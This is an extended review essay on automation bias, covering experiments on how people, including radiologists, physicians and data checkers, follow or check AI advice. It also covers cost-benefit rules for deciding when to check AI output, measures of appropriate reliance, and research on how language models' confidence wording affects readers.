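Researchers need the group with no advice to tell how many bugs the programmers would have missed anyway, which comparing the two labels can't show. The verdicts also have to be identical, since otherwise one source might persuade people by giving better reasons.

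Skitka also asked whether people who make commission errors fail to look at other information or look at it and dismiss it. In three further studies, 200 students read about emergencies in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed. In one scenario, the computer indicated that an aircraft's first engine was on fire, while the gauges showed that the second was failing. The students learned how reliable each source was, for example 80% for the computer and 90% for the gauges, and chose which to follow.

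Skitka scored each choice +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. The averages in the three studies were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04, so there was no overall preference for the computer when both answers were visible. In the aircraft scenario, most students followed whichever source was more reliable. These results suggest that students in the flight simulation had mostly failed to look at the gauges.

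In the other two scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power plant, students preferred to act. For example, they tended to follow the computer when it recommended shutting down the reactor (an average of 0.36) and the gauges when they indicated a shutdown (−0.38). The aid in the flight simulation usually prompted students to press something, so this preference may account for some of their commission errors.

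The emergencies were imagined, and few real reviewers know the exact reliability of each source. Gauges are also instruments, so the studies compared one kind of machine with another and offer little evidence on whether people favor machines over other people.

### How people treat human and AI advisers

Research on whether people generally prefer advice from machines has produced two opposing terms. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described "algorithm aversion". Their participants became less willing to rely on a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported "algorithm appreciation", in which people gave identical advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm.

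The two findings are compatible, since Dietvorst's participants turned against an algorithm after seeing it make errors. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* suggests that people expect automated systems to be perfect, so they take one error as proof of a deeper fault, whereas they blame a person's error on circumstances. According to *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, aversion to algorithms also depends on the stakes and on how subjective the task seems, with dating advice seen as more subjective than data analysis.

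Studies of financial advice also give mixed results on whether people trust AI or humans more. The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) describes a study in which 3,600 people believed stock forecasts from human analysts more than forecasts from AI. Naming ChatGPT instead of "an AI model" did not make the forecasts more believable. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment at a bank, customers followed advice from a human adviser working with AI more than advice from AI alone. But in the three experiments of *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025), with 1,176 participants, people followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more often than a financial professional's and were more satisfied with them. When participants could choose their adviser, most still picked the professional.

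People's choice of adviser is therefore a poor predictor of whose advice will influence them. Andreas Kappes and colleagues at City St George's, University of London, found a similar mismatch in investment experiments with more than 1,250 people, reported in 2026. Participants preferred human advisers, but AI advice influenced their decisions about as much as human advice did.

In earlier work from the same group, Musso and Kappes (2023) asked 138 people in one experiment and 578 in another whether they preferred an AI or a human adviser. Participants then played an investment game for 32 or 26 rounds with either AI or human advice, and their pay depended on the results. Musso reports in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* that people made similar use of both kinds of advice. Similarly, Sah and colleagues found that people's ratings of an adviser did not always match how far they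 followed the advice.

There is also evidence against a preference for machines. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* summarizes a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), which found that people generally prefer human advice when they have to act on it, but regard AI advice as equally valid when they are only evaluating it. If this holds for reviewers, it suggests that they resist AI output.

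*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* reports that participants agreed with clinical advice equally often whether it came from a person or an algorithm, but took longer to accept the algorithm's. To explain this, the researchers modeled each decision as a running score that moves toward "agree" or "disagree" as the person takes in evidence. The person answers once the score reaches a limit on either side. The limits were farther apart for algorithmic advice, so participants wanted more evidence before they answered. The score also started closer to "agree". For a reviewer, this starting point amounts to a lenient acceptance threshold, which was reasonable here because the advice was usually right.

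In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, people likewise treated AI and human advice as about equally informative. Human advisers exerted more social pressure to conform than AI advisers when the two were equally reliable, but this difference did not recur when the advisers' accuracy varied.

Two experiments from 2026 come close to the three-group design. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was always the better deal. Compared with no advice, an AI chatbot raised the share of good choices by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted the better fund, and lowered it by almost 30 points when it promoted the worse one. Human advisers also steered people toward the fund they promoted, but had significantly less effect.

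Participants dealt with a real chatbot or a real person, so the chatbot's greater effect may reflect differences in the advice as well as a preference for machines. Language models can produce a detailed case for either fund in seconds. In Cheung (2026), *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, chatbots shared more facts than human advisers and justified their recommendations more often. Participants found the chatbots more trustworthy and convincing, but they made similar donations whether they had talked to a chatbot, a person or nobody. Neither kind of advice had an effect, possibly because a donation has no correct answer that an adviser could supply.

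Together, these studies give little support to the idea that people accept AI output because they generally like machines. Whether people prefer machines or humans varies from study to study. When a task has a correct answer, being given an answer at all has a more consistent effect than this preference does, even on people who would rather have asked a human.

### Doctors with faulty AI advice

Some of the clearest evidence that wrong advice can mislead experts comes from medicine. In an experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and graded each on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a grade that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

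| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82% | 46% |

The differences between the columns are very large, but they do not measure only the harm from wrong advice. All the radiologists saw a suggestion on every mammogram, so the left column includes help from correct suggestions. Some of the errors in the right column might have happened without any suggestion.

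In a 2024 pathology experiment, Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images, once alone and once with AI advice. The advice improved the experts' performance overall, but in 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone changed to a wrong answer after receiving wrong advice. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, although it seemed to make them more severe.

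The 7% figure is far smaller than the drops in the mammography experiment, partly because it includes only answers that were right before the advice and wrong after it. It leaves out errors that the expert would have made anyway. Experiments on automation bias can therefore report very different rates even when people behave similarly in them.

Researchers have since run similar tests with language models. In a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose, with recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the physicians received recommendations without planted errors, and the other half received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. Diagnostic scores averaged 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about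 23 percentage points lower in the second group.

All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and they were free to use other sources or ignore the recommendations. The comparison group received good advice rather than none, so part of the gap reflects help that the other group did not receive. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4o, the model used in the study, but the researchers planted the errors themselves. A better model would give doctors fewer wrong recommendations, but doctors would not necessarily catch a larger share of them.

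### Checking emissions figures

Many people who review AI output do more routine work, such as checking data that a program has extracted from documents. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied this with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw 10 tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure, such as a company's direct emissions in 2020, and the worker had to say whether it was correct. The figures were presented as extracted by an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them all. They measured performance on the last seven tables, where four figures were wrong and three were right.

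The experiment varied three conditions. Some workers had to supply the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while others only had to mark it as wrong. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Half the workers could earn a bonus of £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate 10%.

Workers who had to supply a correction accepted more of the AI's wrong figures. This fits the idea that people avoid extra effort, since accepting a figure took one click and rejecting it meant finding another. But these workers also rejected fewer right figures, possibly because they sometimes looked up the value and found that the AI's figure was right. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference was not significant in a statistical model that allowed for differences between workers.

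Neither the bonus nor the accuracy of the first three figures had a consistent effect. The accuracy result is a little surprising given learned carelessness, though three figures may be too few to create a habit. The bonus was small and most workers could not win it, so larger rewards might still help.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with less favorable views caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more of the correct figures.

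Beck and colleagues conclude that skeptics are better at this kind of review, but four of the seven figures were wrong, which favored the skeptics. A worker who rejected everything would have been 57% accurate, and one who accepted everything 43%. The skeptics may have rejected figures more readily without being better at telling right ones from wrong ones. If only one figure in ten had been wrong, the same readiness to reject could have made them less accurate than the enthusiasts.

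Workers' accuracy also depended heavily on the type of error. They caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. Only 21% of workers accepted a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with two ways of measuring emissions from electricity. Every worker saw AI suggestions, so it is impossible to tell how many of these mistakes came from automation bias and how many from a lack of knowledge.

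### Whether expertise protects

Knowledge clearly helps people catch a system's errors. The very experienced radiologists, of whom there were only five, were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to be right when the suggestion was wrong, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. In a 1998 simulation, pilots with about 440 hours of flying noticed more automation failures than nonpilots, but both groups showed complacency. The University of Bayreuth (2026) reports that in Greubel and colleagues' experiment, misleading AI advice also swayed participants who knew more about finance.

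Experts can also rely too little on a system, rejecting good advice because they are confident in their own judgment. Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

Expertise helps a reviewer recognize an error only if the reviewer looks for one. In Mosier and colleagues' cockpit study, all the participants were pilots, but those who felt personally accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. Making pilots accountable as part of the experiment did not produce this effect, so the pilots who felt accountable may already have been more careful.

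## When accepting output unchecked is a mistake

A programmer who examined every line of every AI-written change would catch more bugs but get little else done. Some checks take more time than the errors they prevent would justify. Skipping a check is a mistake only if the check was worth making, which depends on how often the output is wrong, how much damage an error does, and how good the check is.

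### A rule for deciding whether to check

Suppose a reviewer can either accept an output as it stands or check it first. The check is worth making if

p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·K > c

where p is the probability that the output is wrong, d is the probability that the check finds the error if there is one, and L is the loss that finding it avoids. A check can also do harm, because reviewers sometimes reject sound output. The probability of this is f, and K is the cost of each such rejection, for example in needless rework. The cost of the check itself is c.

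In the online shop, suppose that reading a diff costs $40 of a programmer's time and catches half of all bugs. Each bug caught saves the shop $5,000. The programmer also wrongly rejects 5% of correct changes, and each wrong rejection costs $100.

| Chance of a bug | Expected loss avoided | Expected cost of false alarms | Value of the check | Worth $40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $25.00 | $4.95 | $20.05 | No |
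| 2% | $50.00 | $4.90 | $45.10 | Yes |
| 10% | $250.00 | $4.50 | $245.50 | Yes |

Checking breaks even when the chance of a bug is about 1.8%. Suppose the agent's confident summary leads the programmer to believe that the chance is 1% when it is really 2%. The programmer then skips the check, which would be the right decision if the belief were true but is a mistake given the real risk.

This mistake costs only about $5 per change on average, because 2% is just above the break-even point. If the real chance were 10%, the same belief would cost about $205 per change. Believing an agent too readily can therefore cost much more than doubting it too much, since an unnecessary check in this example never costs more than $45 for the programmer's time and the occasional false alarm.

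Checking takes much more effort in some kinds of work than in others. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about AI in regulated companies, argues that this effort may limit the use of AI more than the frequency of errors does. Comparing an extracted figure with the source document is much quicker than finding the figure, so a company can check every figure and still save money. In work that depends on judgment, checking an answer can take nearly as long as reaching one, so the saving disappears.

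A reviewer can also reject output without checking it. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) analyzes this choice for a reviewer who has a rough idea of whether an output is right and can pay for a reliable check. The check is worth buying only when the chance of an error is neither too low nor too high. With the shop's figures and a $40 check that never errs, the programmer should pay for it when the chance of a bug is between 0.8% and 60%. If the chance is lower, the programmer should accept the change, and if it is higher, send the change back unread.

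### How long to check

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which the chance of missing a defect falls steadily with time. In one example, a defect takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, but wastes 600 minutes if it is missed. Drafts are then worth checking only if more than about 0.85% of them are defective. Above that rate, the best checking time rises slowly, from about 4 minutes when 2% of drafts are defective to about 12 minutes when 10% are.

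If a reviewer always spends the optimal amount of time checking, defects get through at the same rate, 0.85%, in both cases. In this model, a better AI system saves the reviewer time but does not improve the finished work until its error rate falls below the break-even point.

Lijo also estimates the time lost by trusting the system too much. If 10% of drafts are defective but the reviewer believes that only 1% are, the reviewer saves about 12 minutes per draft, but dealing with the extra defects turns that into a net loss of about 33 minutes. Overestimating the error rate tenfold would waste only about 7 minutes. These figures depend on the assumed search formula, but under any formula, trusting the system more gives a reviewer no reason to check for longer.

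Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer that checked short briefs, each with nine figures from company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafting system made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The reviewer was a language model with explicit instructions about costs, so the result is weak evidence of how people behave.

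### Complacency or sensible sampling

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, argued in 2000 that nobody can tell whether a person is complacent without knowing how much monitoring the situation requires.

1. A person with several instruments to watch can attend to only one at a time, so each look at one takes time from the others.
2. The best rate of looking at an instrument depends on how often it shows a problem and how much a missed problem costs. A very reliable system deserves only occasional looks.
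3. Someone who looks at the best rate will still miss problems that come and go between looks.
4. A missed problem therefore does not show that the person looked too seldom. To show that, researchers have to work out the best rate and find that the person fell short of it.
5. Studies that reported complacency had generally counted missed problems without working out the best rate.

Moray and Inagaki concluded that much of what is called complacency may be close to the best a person can do. For example, an operator who looks at a warning light every 30 seconds will miss two thirds of warnings that last 10 seconds. If other instruments need the rest of the operator's attention, checking the light more often would mean missing something else. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on aviation safety, quotes their remark that such behavior "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

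People can usually take longer to review AI output than to respond to a warning light, but their time is still limited. Suppose a programmer has time to check only 20 of 100 equally risky changes and finds half the bugs in those 20. On average, 90% of the bugs will get through, even if the programmer is conscientious.

The argument shows that a count of missed errors cannot prove complacency, but it does not show that people divide their attention well. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* compares data from earlier flight simulations with a calculated best pattern of looking. People with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the best pattern would have allowed. But they became more efficient over time, which does not fit the idea that complacency caused their poor monitoring.

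In Skitka and colleagues' flight simulation, the students with the computer aid skipped checks but followed the target no better than those without it, which gives more reason for doubt.

### What the reviewer may not know

Even reviewers who want to follow the checking rule will struggle to estimate p, because a run of successes is weaker evidence than it feels. In Lijo's example, a reviewer would need to audit 352 drafts and find no defects before concluding with 95% confidence that checking was not worthwhile. For the shop's break-even point of 1.8%, the reviewer would need to audit 166 changes without finding a bug if the audits catch every bug, or about 330 if they catch only half.

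People often rely on far less evidence. Aerossurance describes a 2015 near miss involving railway workers near Doncaster, England. They had walked back along the track earlier that day with trains running, and because nothing had happened, they assumed they could safely do it again after lunch. By Lijo's formula, one success is consistent with a failure rate as high as 95%.

An average error rate can also mislead, because AI output is more reliable on some tasks than on others. Suppose 80 of the shop's changes are routine, with a 0.5% chance of a bug, and 20 affect payments, with an 8% chance. The average is 2%, so under the rule it seems worth checking all 100, for a net gain of about $510. Checking only the 20 payment changes would gain about $3,110. People may even adjust their reliance on AI in the wrong direction. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026)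 cites research in which people relied on AI more for harder tasks, even where it was less accurate.

The rule also treats each output separately, but errors can be related. If an agent misunderstands how discount codes work, the same bug may appear in twenty changes. Finding it once would lead the programmer to the rest, so the first check is worth much more than the rule suggests.

*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models how errors can also spread through a chain of AI agents in which each works from the previous one's output. Suppose each step has a 2% chance of introducing an error, and a check before each step removes half of any existing errors. After many steps, about 3.9% of outputs will be wrong. Without the checks, errors accumulate until almost every output is wrong. Someone who based p on a single step would therefore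 undervalue the checks.

Rare disasters make L equally hard to estimate. Suppose 99 bugs in 100 cost the shop $1,000 each and the other costs $400,000. The average is about $5,000, but if 2% of changes have a bug, the expensive kind turns up only about once in 5,000 changes. A programmer who has never seen one might reasonably put L at $1,000. A check would then seem worth only about $5, so the programmer would stop checking.

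### When someone else bears the loss

Reviewers sometimes understand a risk and accept it anyway, which is easier when someone else will bear the consequences. Aerossurance's article describes a 2012 paper by Gemma Innes-Jones, who proposed replacing the label "complacency" with a distinction between failing to notice a risk and tolerating it.

Suppose the programmer bears the full $40 cost of a check but only a tenth of the loss from a missed bug. If the chance of a bug is 10%, the check is worth about $245 to the shop but at most $25 to the programmer. The programmer then has a sensible reason to make what is a mistake for the shop and skip the check, even without automation bias or a confident summary.

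Huang and colleagues model this conflict mathematically. A worker can do a task alone, give it to an AI system, or give it to the system and check the result. The worker weighs the chance of success against the effort, while the employer has different stakes. Workers who are bad at spotting AI errors gain little from checking and may stop, which can make their work less valuable to the employer than it was before they had AI. A very small difference in checking skill can separate a worker who checks from one who doesn't. Improving the AI does not always help, because it can encourage some workers to hand over too much.

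Lijo gives a simpler example in which two analysts receive the same AI-written brief. One spends 34 minutes on it and corrects two wrong figures. The other reads it, likes it, and finishes in six minutes, leaving the wrong figures for someone else to deal with. A manager who measures only speed will prefer the second analyst.

### Definitions of appropriate reliance

Researchers call relying on AI as much as one should "appropriate reliance", but they disagree about what that means. The traditional definition is based only on the outcome, so reliance is appropriate whenever it is neither overreliance nor underreliance.

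Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, also consider what the person thought before seeing the advice. They use two measures, whose formulas *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces:

relative AI reliance = times the person switched to the right answer ÷ times the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = times the person kept the right answer ÷ times the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

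Suppose a radiologist judges 100 scans as "tumor" or "no tumor", sees an AI system's answers, and then makes final decisions.

| First judgment and AI advice | Scans | Right final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 62 | 62 |
| Radiologist wrong, AI right | 20 | 12 |
| Radiologist right, AI wrong | 10 | 7 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **81** |

Relative AI reliance is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and relative self-reliance is 7 out of 10, or 70%. The other 70 scans count toward neither. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), reliance can be appropriate under this approach only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The radiologist falls just short of this, making the right final decision on 81 scans, while the AI system alone is right on 82.

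The same example shows a problem with the traditional definition. The radiologist would have done better by always following the AI, yet overreliance looks like the bigger problem because the radiologist accepted wrong advice on 11 scans and rejected right advice on 8. Guo, Wu and colleagues point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that real experiments have produced this contradiction.

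They solve this by comparing the person with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. They measure reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI. The radiologist followed it in 15 of 30. Someone who couldn't tell which of those 30 scans the AI had right would do best to follow it every time, since it was right on 20. Someone who could always tell would follow it on exactly those 20. By either standard, the radiologist relied on the AI too little.

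Guo and colleagues then divide the lost performance into two parts. If the scans contain enough information to tell good advice from bad, a perfect decision-maker would get all 30 disagreements right. A decision-maker who could follow the AI only 15 times, but chose the best 15, would get 25 right. The radiologist got 19, so they lost five right answers by following the AI too seldom and six by following it on the wrong scans.

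This division can change what a designer should try to fix. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with AI help. Participants relied on the AI too much, but this accounted for very little of their lost performance. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have helped little.

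Scores based on outcomes can hide this difference. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people rejected wrong advice about as often without explanations (40.0%) as with them (37.7%). The paper warns against treating the higher scores as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

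### A reasonable check that misses the bug

Suppose the programmer knows that an agent's change has a 2% chance of containing a bug, makes the $40 check, finds nothing and approves the change, but it turns out to contain a bug. This will happen regularly to careful people, because the check finds only half of all bugs. After the clean check, the chance of a bug was about 1.1%. A second check, even if equally likely to find the bug, would have been worth only about $22, so approving the change was the right decision on the information available.

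Suppose another programmer approves a change without checking it. The change had a 10% chance of containing a bug but turns out to have none. The definitions apply very differently to the two programmers.

| | Careful check, defective change approved | No check, sound change approved |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional definition | Overreliance | Appropriate |
| Schemmer and colleagues | A failure of self-reliance if the programmer first thought the change was defective, otherwise not counted | Correct reliance on AI if the programmer first thought the change was defective, otherwise not counted |
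| Comparison with a rational reviewer | Reasonable | A mistake |

The last row extends Guo and colleagues' idea. Their measure covers only cases where the person and the AI disagree, and it is a rate over many decisions. They credit Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld with a similar distinction between judging reliance by its outcome and judging the strategy behind it.

Outcomes are easier to grade than decisions, because an experimenter who plants errors knows which answers are wrong. Judging whether a decision was reasonable given the information available also requires knowing what the reviewer had reason to expect. In Beck and colleagues' experiment on emissions data, four of the seven scored figures were wrong. A worker who expected errors to be rare might have checked the figures quickly, which would be sensible for ordinary output, but every wrong figure they accepted would still have counted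 as overreliance.

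## How language models express confidence and how readers respond

Whether an output is worth checking depends on how likely it is to be wrong, which reviewers often judge from its wording. A language model's wording can be a poor guide, even when the model's internal calculations contain a useful sign that the output may be wrong.

### Three kinds of confidence

A language model writes by calculating a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. When it answers a multiple-choice question, researchers with access to these probabilities can see its internal confidence, which is the probability it gave to each of "A", "B", "C" and "D". Expressed confidence is how sure the answer sounds, and reader confidence is how likely a reader thinks the answer is to be right.

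*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how far a reader's confidence in an answer can exceed the probability the model gave it. In the paper's made-up example, a model gives answer C a probability of 46% and then writes an explanation of why the answer is C. A person who reads only the question and the explanation puts the chance that C is right at 95%.

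Internal confidence is harder to define for longer work. No single word in a pull request stands for "this code is correct", so there is no single probability to measure. One workaround is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and record the probability the model assigns to the word "true". Steyvers and colleagues did this for short answers to trivia questions.

### What the wording leaves out

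The study tested three models that are now several generations old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o). The questions were chosen to cover the range of internal confidence fairly evenly, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. This gave participants plenty of right and wrong answers to tell apart, but the scores don't show how accurate models are today.

In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's ordinary explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence in two ways.

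The calibration gap is the difference between how well readers' confidence in a model and the model's internal confidence match its real accuracy. Readers' estimates had a much larger calibration error than the models' internal confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy.

The discrimination gap is the difference in how well the two kinds of confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. To measure it, the researchers took pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and counted how often the right one had the higher confidence. Guessing would give 50%.

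| Model and type of question | Internal confidence | Reader confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 78% | 59% |

The models' explanations therefore left out information about likely errors that their internal numbers contained. The participants also had little knowledge of their own to rely on. In the multiple-choice experiments, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. A specialist reading the same explanations might have spotted more of the errors.

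### Longer explanations and matched wording

The second experiment, with 179 people, varied the confidence and length of the explanations. Each began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and short ones 34. A third kind gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words.

Readers responded strongly to the statements of confidence, as the confidence heuristic would predict. They were also more confident in long explanations than in short ones, and least confident in bare answers. In signal detection terms, the extra length made readers more lenient but not more sensitive, meaning it did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% on the paired comparison with long explanations and 57% with bare answers, which is no real difference.

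Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. They reanalyzed data from the second experiment, keeping only the cases where the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low internal confidence. In these cases, both gaps were smaller than in the first experiment.

However, matched wording did not improve participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions. Participants could better tell which of the model's answers were doubtful, but they did not know the correct ones. Such a warning would be more useful to a reviewer who can look something up or send work back.

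### Hedges and plain statements

Some expressions of doubt reduce readers' reliance on AI more than others. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with the engine less often and answered more questions correctly, though some still accepted its wrong answers. An impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

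However, Gaertig and Simmons found that people think less of human advisers who say they are "not sure". If readers judge AI systems the same way, the phrase that helps them most may also make them like the system less, which matters for how developers train it.

The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave three models nearly 7,500 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and prompted them to express how much confidence they had in their answers. GPT-4o, the best of the three, was wrong in about 15% of the answers it worded with strong certainty, with rates of 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin.

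These rates are more informative when compared with the models' overall error rates. GPT-4o got about 19% of the English questions wrong, so its strong wording was some sign that an answer was right. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, was wrong in 36% of its strongly worded English answers and about 33% of its English answers overall. Like the colleague in the earlier example who always sounded sure, its strong wording didn't help readers tell which answers were right.

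Rathi and colleagues also recruited bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 for each language pair. Participants saw hard geography questions with only the first words of an AI system's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants relied on strongly worded replies | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
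| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Both together (the two rates multiplied) | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

Rathi and colleagues call the last row the risk of overreliance. The figure is rough because the two rates come from different sets of questions, and because people who could see the full answers might reject some of the wrong ones. It also doesn't show that relying on the answers was unwise. In English, GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were right 89% of the time, which may be accurate enough for someone to accept the answer to a trivia question without looking it up.

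Most of GPT-4o's answers in Japanese included a hedge, in line with how Japanese speakers commonly write, but the same bilingual participants were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English. This is partly reasonable, because when most answers include a hedge, it gives little warning about any particular answer.

Language models' answers also rarely include a statement of confidence unless someone asks for one. People rely on plain answers, such as "The answer is...", even more than on ones that begin with "I'm certain". Removing every "definitely" from a model's output would therefore not stop people from relying on it too much.

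### Warm and conversational answers

A friendly tone can also make readers trust an answer too much. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that warmth made people more likely to agree with a chatbot's incorrect answers. Participants had fact-checking tools, but some always checked and others never did, depending on their individual characteristics.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was "ridiculously wrong". Many people assume machines lack intuition and human judgment, and a conversational style seems to weaken this assumption. Sundar also points out that a chatbot replies to a person's exact question, so the answer seems tailored to them.

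Even if a developer makes a model's statements of confidence honest, readers might still trust its answers too much because they are warm, conversational or long. An answer can have all of these qualities without claiming to be certain.

### When an AI answer replaces "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether having an AI system's answer changes people's willingness to answer at all. The studies discussed so far measured how much people believed the AI's answer. In five experiments with 3,132 people, everyone was asked the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer.

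The researchers picked details they expected to be largely missing from online text, so that a language model would tend to invent them. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost every question wrong, but participants did not know this.

In Study 1a, half of the 314 participants could ask the model each question before answering. The model failed to reply to about 10% of requests, so Study 1b repeated the experiment with 310 new people, using wrong answers recorded earlier. Study 2 (812 people) added payments for some participants, who gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by declining to answer. In Study 3 (843 people), a reminder of this rule appeared with every question. In Study 4 (853 people), the model's answer appeared automatically instead of on request.

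The table gives the share of the six questions that participants declined to answer and the share they got right.

| Study | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
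| 4, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In every comparison, "I don't know" almost disappeared when AI advice was available, and most of the answers that replaced it were wrong. In the part of Study 3 without money, people on their own answered 28% of the questions correctly, declined to answer 32% and got the other 40% wrong. People with AI got 87% wrong and answered fewer correctly than people without it, so the advice must have replaced some answers they would otherwise have got right.

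Only Study 2 measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 for people working alone and 75.9 for those with AI. With money at stake, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5. Fewer people declined to answer in this study than in the others, even without AI, perhaps because having to rate their confidence encouraged them to guess.

Money had a limited effect. When wrong answers cost them money, people asked for AI advice on fewer of the six questions, 4.93 instead of 5.44 in Study 2 and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in Study 3. Money also improved accuracy in all three studies for people with access to AI, but only in Study 2 for people without it.

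Money had less effect on how often people declined to answer. It made no significant difference in Study 2. In Study 3, where participants saw the reminders, it raised the share of questions they declined both with and without AI. In Study 4, the increase was significant only with AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI advice would weaken this effect, but they did not find this in any of the three studies.

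The incentives were small, but following the AI cost people a lot relative to those incentives. Under the payment rule, the average result in Study 3 works out to a loss over the six questions of about 3 cents for people working alone and about 36 cents for people with AI.

The researchers chose questions on which the AI advice would be wrong, so these figures do not estimate the harm that AI advice does in everyday life. Newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) were often right when the researchers tried the questions on them, though all three failed on the hardest one, about the vehicle a character drives in the Italian film *Like a Cat on a Highway*. With a model that is usually right, the same readiness to follow its advice would raise people's scores. The experiments do not show whether "I don't know" answers would decline as much with such a model.

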